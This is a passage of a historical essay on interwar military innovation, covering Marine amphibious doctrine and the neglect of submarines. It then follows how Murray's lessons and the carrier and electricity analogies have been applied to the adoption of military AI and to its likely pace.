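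In 1915 the British and their allies landed at Gallipoli to drive the Ottoman Empire out of the war. It was the most famous recent amphibious landing, and its disastrous failure seemed to show that assaults from the sea no longer made sense. By Murray's account, British military schools studied Gallipoli only to prove that such landings were impossible. The Marine Corps Schools at Quantico, Virginia, also asked what the attackers could have done differently. Murray, citing Millett's chapter in the 1996 volume, reported that amphibious operations grew from 25 percent of the Quantico curriculum in the mid-1920s to 60 percent in the 1930s.

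The Marines also wanted a distinctive mission because it would help their small service survive. Policing duties in the Caribbean slowed their progress during the 1920s. In the early 1930s they formed the Fleet Marine Force, and by 1934 they had written the *Tentative Manual for Landing Operations*, which they then tested with the Navy in landing exercises. Millett's chapter, which Murray quotes, describes landings by day and by night, smoke screens, feints, several kinds of naval and air bombardment, and attacks on broad and narrow fronts. The planners eventually decided that surprise would not be enough and that a landing force needed local superiority in the air, at sea and on the ground.

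*Getting the Shells to Fall Where You Want Them* (2020) disputes the traditional view that the Marines solved nearly every problem they could have foreseen. It argues that interwar doctrine for fire support, the shelling and bombing that protect troops as they land, gave too little weight to flexible and continuous fire. The criticism is serious because troops on an open beach depend on that fire until they can land their own artillery.

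The Japanese mastered landings before the Marines did. In *Assault from the sea*, Millett called the Japanese Army the world's foremost amphibious force in 1921. Of the three countries he studied, only Japan had the doctrine, tactical ideas and forces for landings in 1939. According to Weapons and Warfare, Japanese designers also pioneered landing craft with a ramp at the front, which the United States and others later copied. By 1940 the Americans had sound ideas and plenty of practice but lacked equipment and men. Britain had the least reason to prepare because, until Germany conquered France, it expected to send an army there through friendly ports.

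### Submarines

Officers had to imagine what carriers might do in a future war, but they already knew what submarines could do from the First World War, when German submarines sank more than 5,000 ships (Brady 2002, *In the Shadow of the Fleet*). Britain came through the crisis of 1917 by gathering merchant ships into convoys under naval escort. Herwig's chapter, *Innovation ignored*, examines why Germany, Britain and the United States made so little use of this experience.

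Part of his answer is that submarines fit badly into existing fleets. They are hard to find underwater but become vulnerable once an attack gives them away, and most navies have struggled to define a specific mission for them. Many officers also thought them dishonorable. At the Hague Conference of 1899, Germany, Britain and Russia were willing to ban submarines if everyone else did. France and the United States refused, because submarines were the cheapest way to weaken British control of the sea.

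The leading naval theorists, including the American Alfred Thayer Mahan, offered a more respectable reason by dismissing attacks on merchant shipping as what the historian Peifer calls "an indecisive strategy of the weak". Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign of 1917 partly supported them, since it failed to defeat Britain and brought the United States into the war. Admirals who preferred battleships could therefore cite it as evidence.

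Germany neglected the submarine, the weapon that had served it best. In 1918 Karl Dönitz, a young submarine commander, concluded that several submarines attacking a convoy together, at night and on the surface, would have a very good chance of success. Other German officers reached the same conclusion independently, but none persuaded the high command, according to the Naval Submarine League. Dönitz took charge of Germany's first new submarine flotilla in 1935, but throughout the 1930s the navy's leaders focused on building a large fleet of battleships and heavy cruisers, according to HistoryNet.

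British analysts had used wartime statistics to show that convoys worked, but some senior officers still preferred to patrol the sea lanes, as the Naval Submarine League also recounts. The Royal Navy never seriously studied the campaign of 1917 and 1918 as a whole, and Weapons and Warfare quotes a naval officer who judged that it had to relearn virtually every anti-submarine lesson. During the Second World War, a British unit called WATU developed new anti-submarine tactics and taught them to convoy escort officers (Sloan, 2019). The Royal Navy could have begun that work twenty years earlier with the records it already had.

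The American case is the most useful for judging the carrier story because it involves the same navy. The US Navy devoted almost all its effort in the First World War to fighting submarines, but O'Neil found that this had only a modest effect on its doctrine. The college at Newport and the Fleet Problems did not correct the neglect. Both dealt mainly with how to cross the Pacific and defeat the Japanese fleet, to which carriers and landings were obviously relevant and protecting merchant ships much less so. A navy could thus test some ideas rigorously and nearly ignore others, which is hard to reconcile with the view that innovation depends mainly on a generally open-minded culture.

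American submarines improved steadily in the 1930s, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, so "ignored" is too strong a word for them. The Pacific war plan and reports from crews guided the improvements. Lieutenant Marshall Dana, for example, designed a valve that stopped the burst of air bubbles revealing a submarine's position when it fired a torpedo. The Americans had neglected attacks on merchant shipping more than the submarine itself. During the war their submarines turned to attacking Japan's supply lines and, in Peifer's judgment, waged a more effective campaign than Germany's.

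## From general lessons to advice on military AI, 1996 to 2026

In the three essays that close the 1996 volume, Murray, Millett and Barry Watts moved from the individual cases to military innovation in general. That summer, Murray published an article for serving officers in Joint Force Quarterly (1996) with the same title as the first essay, *Innovation: Past and Future*.

Watts and Murray open the last essay in Murray and Millett with a quotation that helps explain why officers resist new weapons: "Military organizations are societies built around and upon the prevailing weapons systems." On this view, an officer who senses that a new weapon will upset that society is right. The essay also covers how Admiral Moffett got around such resistance. Murray, citing it in 2002, said Moffett had secured the support of leading Republican politicians before he took over the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics.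 His connections later helped produce the rule that only aviators could command carriers. Several officers, including the future admiral William Halsey, then went to flight school to qualify.

Murray set out his general lessons most plainly in his 2000 article and 2002 lectures. Both restated the lessons for military audiences, and Millett and Watts may not have agreed with every point.

### Murray's lessons and the cases that strain them

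The first four lessons here come from the article in Joint Force Quarterly, and the last from the lectures:

- Exercises should test ideas, not confirm what commanders already believe.
- Innovation needs an identifiable enemy.
- Experiments should build on an honest study of recent war, because confusion and chance will disrupt operations whatever the technology.
- Officers must be free to criticize even the most closely held beliefs.
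- Education, experimentation and leadership matter most, while technology and resources are "only enablers".

By 2002 Murray ranked military culture above everything else, and he judged it largely by how seriously officers took their education. More than 95 percent of candidates failed the entrance examination for the German general staff, and nearly half of those who passed then failed the two-year course. At the US Army's infantry school, 50 future generals taught under George Marshall. But the French army also took its war college seriously, and used it to teach a single approved doctrine, so a good school can also spread bad ideas.

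Murray also advised innovators to keep close ties to older forces. His modern example was the first night of the 1991 air war against Iraq, when a few stealth aircraft helped older planes destroy the Iraqi air defenses within hours.

His view of senior leaders changed. In 2000 he wrote that top-down leadership "usually resulted in flawed experimentation". Two years later he called it crucial, citing Moffett and Dowding among others. He now thought it disastrous only when it "decreed the truth".

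British air defense fits neither version well. The ministers who insisted on fighters overruled the air force's professional judgment and turned out to be right. The air force also lacked the self-critical culture that Murray recommended, at least where bombers were concerned. But Dowding, who had set the specifications for the Hurricane and Spitfire fighters as head of research, still built an excellent air defense system within that air force.

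Murray's 2002 version is compatible with this if senior people choose the problem and let trials shape the solution. That advice is sensible but hard to apply in advance. An observer in 1937 would have seen ministers overruling airmen in Britain and General Gamelin restraining tank advocates in France, and could not have told from rank alone who was making the mistake. It would have been more useful to ask whether the person in charge would accept a bad test result.

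The lesson about a specific enemy has more exceptions. No army had a more definite enemy than the French, and many US Army officers also expected another war with Germany, but this did neither army much good. A definite enemy can also narrow preparations too much. The Germans prepared for a war in Central Europe and had neither the supplies nor the intelligence services for the worldwide war they got. The US Navy planned against Japan for two decades but still underestimated Japanese skill, partly because of racial stereotypes, and suffered a humiliating defeat at Savo Island in 1942. Having a particular enemy in mind helps planners ask concrete questions about distance, bases and fuel, but they can still get the answers wrong.

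Murray's evidence also suggests that "only enablers" understates the importance of money. War games at Newport showed as early as 1921 that a fleet crossing the Pacific would need to refuel at sea, but for most of the interwar period the Navy could not afford to work out how.

### The longer peace before 1914

Murray suspected that the years from 1872 to 1914 were a closer precedent than the interwar period, because armed forces then had no war like that of 1914 to 1918 to guide them. The most recent great war, the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 to 1871, was misleading. Prussia won quickly and easily, and European armies took its victories as their model, but Murray credited Bismarck's diplomacy more than the Prussian army. He worried that the easy victory over Iraq in 1991 would mislead Americans in the same way.

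Meanwhile electricity, the telephone, the combustion engine and industrial chemistry were changing civilian life and weapons. Murray rejected the common story that these changes took soldiers by surprise. Military journals discussed the new weapons seriously, but most officers paid little attention. For years the German army's annual maneuvers ended with a cavalry charge led by the Kaiser. In September 1914 a German brigade at Gerdauen, in East Prussia, coordinated its attack with artillery, advanced in open order and lost 2 percent of its men. One of its reserve companies attacked in the old way and lost more than half of its men.

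Even sound experiments failed to scale up. Before the war, forward-thinking gunners had worked out how to hit targets they could not see, but they had done so with only a few guns. They struggled to apply the method on battlefields with far more targets.

This precedent weakens the advice to study the last war, since careful students of 1871 could still learn the wrong lessons from it. Murray put his hopes in officers educated to adapt. In September 2001 he also wrote that he expected no major American conflict for decades. The war in Ukraine has since given armed forces a large recent war to study, so the 2020s are somewhat more like the 1920s than he foresaw.

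### Carriers as a model for AI

Owen Daniels, a Georgetown University researcher who held a fellowship named after Andrew Marshall, applied this tradition to AI in two articles. *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (Daniels, 2022) used the same four elements as Krepinevich's 1992 assessment. Daniels found that AI was improving quickly but unevenly, and that it often failed in conditions it hadn't been trained for. AI had begun to enter military systems, but neither the United States nor China had changed how its military was organized because of it.

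Daniels published this three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has improved so much since then that his technical reservations are out of date. His point about organization, which he took from Marshall, is more durable because better models alone would not disprove it.

The following year, in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, Daniels drew lessons from the US Navy's experience with carriers. He recommended planning against China specifically, as the Navy had planned against Japan. He also called for realistic exercises and said that designers of war games should not assume AI will perform consistently. He stressed the importance of bureaucratic skill like Moffett's, though supporters of AI have to win over the whole Defense Department, not just one service. He acknowledged that luck also played a part, since the loss of battleships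 at Pearl Harbor arguably forced the Navy to rely on carriers.

He saw several limits to the analogy. A carrier is one kind of ship in one service, while AI has uses in every service, from navigation to data analysis. An AI program that works in one setting may also fail in another. Moffett's bureau worked inside the Navy, whereas in 2023 the Pentagon's main AI office sat at the policy level and the services were expected to create most of the applications. Companies and universities were also ahead of the military in developing AI.

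Daniels drew on the same history as the 1996 volume but did not cite it, and his account of Japan is weaker as a result. He wrote that the Japanese navy failed to develop officers with aviation experience and missed the carrier's value. Till, in his chapter of the volume, ranks the Japanese first in understanding naval aircraft. Daniels also credited American naval leaders with seeing that aircraft were displacing the battleship, although official reports on the Fleet Problems were still written on the assumption that battleships would decide a war. If Till is right, the American victory depended less on superior foresight than Daniels suggested, and more on the capacity to train pilots, build ships and correct mistakes during the war. A country preparing for military AI would then have reason to worry less about predicting AI's best use and more about how quickly it could change course.

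Dave Lewis's *Learning to Fly* (2026) cites the volume only lightly. Lewis is a retired vice admiral who teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School and once ran the Pentagon's contract management agency. He cites Richard Muller's chapter on close air support in arguing that the US Army failed to spread or retain what it learned about aviation. For the Royal Navy, he relies on an earlier book by Till.

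Lewis argues that belief in aircraft mattered less than who was learning to use them. In the US Army, a small group of advocates held most of the knowledge, which was easily lost when they left or fell from favor. The Royal Air Force learned a great deal, but the Royal Navy's needs reached it slowly or not at all. The US Navy spread the work among pilots, deck crews, engineers and commanders, so knowledge survived in routines and equipment as well as in people. Aircraft also met less resistance there because they extended what the fleet could do. Lewis recommends the same distributed approach for AI, autonomous systems, cyber operations and space. He warns against programs that push responsibility outward but keep authority at the center, which he considers common in current weapons buying.

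British air defense is also a problem for Lewis's argument. The Royal Air Force is his clearest example of harmful central control, yet it built the most effective air-defense system of its day. This is probably because its own pilots and controllers used that system, whereas naval aviation served another organization. Central control therefore seems to do most harm when it separates developers from users. Lewis comes close to saying this when he grants that the air force learned well within its own boundaries and that the US Navy combined central coordination with local experiment. He doesn't examine any AI programs, so his advice about them is an inference from the history of military aircraft.

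### Electricity instead of carriers

Other writers think the carrier is the wrong comparison for AI. Horowitz wrote in *Artificial intelligence international competition and the balance of power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. Ding and Dafoe worked out what would follow if this were true in *Engines of Power* (2021), and published a journal version under the same title in 2023.

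Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning that it keeps improving, spreads across many uses and changes the technologies around it. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more after they gave each machine its own motor and reorganized the plant. Based on such cases, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to affect armed forces slowly, in many small ways, and partly through industry. For example, Britain owned 154 airplanes when the First World War began, and electricity helped it raise production to 30,000 a year by the end of the war.

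People at the time were bad at predicting the military uses of electricity. Popular writers expected electric death rays, but the important early uses were searchlights, firing guns and, above all, communications. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and prolific inventor of electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Within about a decade, ships could hardly operate without it. Ding and Dafoe think that today's attention to autonomous weapons may be a similar mistake, and that AI will matter more in logistics, intelligence and communications.

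Ding and Dafoe also argue that a general-purpose technology favors armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. Russia jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, but ten years later its army went into the Battle of Tannenberg so short of equipment and trained operators that the Germans could read its marching orders. Russia's submarines, by contrast, were close to British standards. They conclude that Russia's weak electrical industry held it back more than general backwardness did. The comparison is ingenious but imperfect, because Russian submarines depended on German engines. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case cannot establish a general theory.

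By this argument, countries with many competent AI engineers should benefit more from military AI than countries with a few brilliant ones. In one of Horowitz's scenarios, commercial AI spreads quickly and narrows the gap between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army can buy AI, as it could once buy a dynamo, without putting it to use throughout the force.

They do not use the 1996 volume, although they take their definition of military effectiveness from an earlier study that Millett and Murray also did for Marshall. They point out that a review of 60 cases of military innovation never mentions electricity. The 1996 volume's choice of cases has nearly the same gap, but Alan Beyerchen's chapter partly fills it by following the development of radar. Radar is their best example of a late military use of electricity, and it rests on principles that Heinrich Hertz demonstrated in 1888.

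Radar also shows a gap in their argument. Germany's sets were at least as good as Britain's, but Britain had the better command system. Industrial strength can put a technology within a country's reach without ensuring that its forces use it well. The carrier and electricity analogies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because carriers show how a service learns to use one application, while electricity shows how many applications add up across a whole country.

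### How much time is there?

Ding and Dafoe base their estimate of the pace on American factories, which took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity. The current wave of AI began in the early 2010s, so with the same delay its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. But in their own account, electricity spread throughout the armed forces only around the Second World War, some sixty years after the early inventions, and that delay would put the date for AI in the 2070s. Important weapons and methods can still arrive early in a slow transformation. The British fleet had radio in 1900, only twelve years after Hertz's demonstration.

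AI may also spread faster than electricity did. Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that the wait for economic gains has shortened with each new general-purpose technology. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, agrees that such technologies usually have gradual effects but argues that AI could prove revolutionary. AI can already write much of the software that an organization needs to adopt it, whereas electricity could not help redesign a factory. But AI cannot change an army's promotion rules or decide who commands whom, and changes of this kind were slow in several interwar cases.

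The interwar services had about twenty years. If the current wave of AI began in 2012, armed forces in 2026 are fourteen years into it. Fourteen years after the armistice of 1918, German generals had just rewritten their doctrine and their troops were practicing with plywood tanks. If the wave began with the release of ChatGPT, armed forces are only four years in, which corresponds to 1922, when Seeckt held his first motorized exercise. By either count, it would be too early to conclude that AI will not transform warfare just because no army has yet reorganized around it.

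Rapid progress also makes Murray's main lesson harder to follow, because test results go out of date. In the 1920s an honest trial would have shown that carriers could not replace battleships, and it took more than a decade of better aircraft and bombs to change that. The AI weaknesses that Daniels listed in 2022 became a poor guide much sooner. An armed force that tests an AI system only once, however rigorously, may write its doctrine for an obsolete model. It would have to repeat its trials with each new generation of models, much as the US Navy kept holding Fleet Problems between 1923 and 1940.
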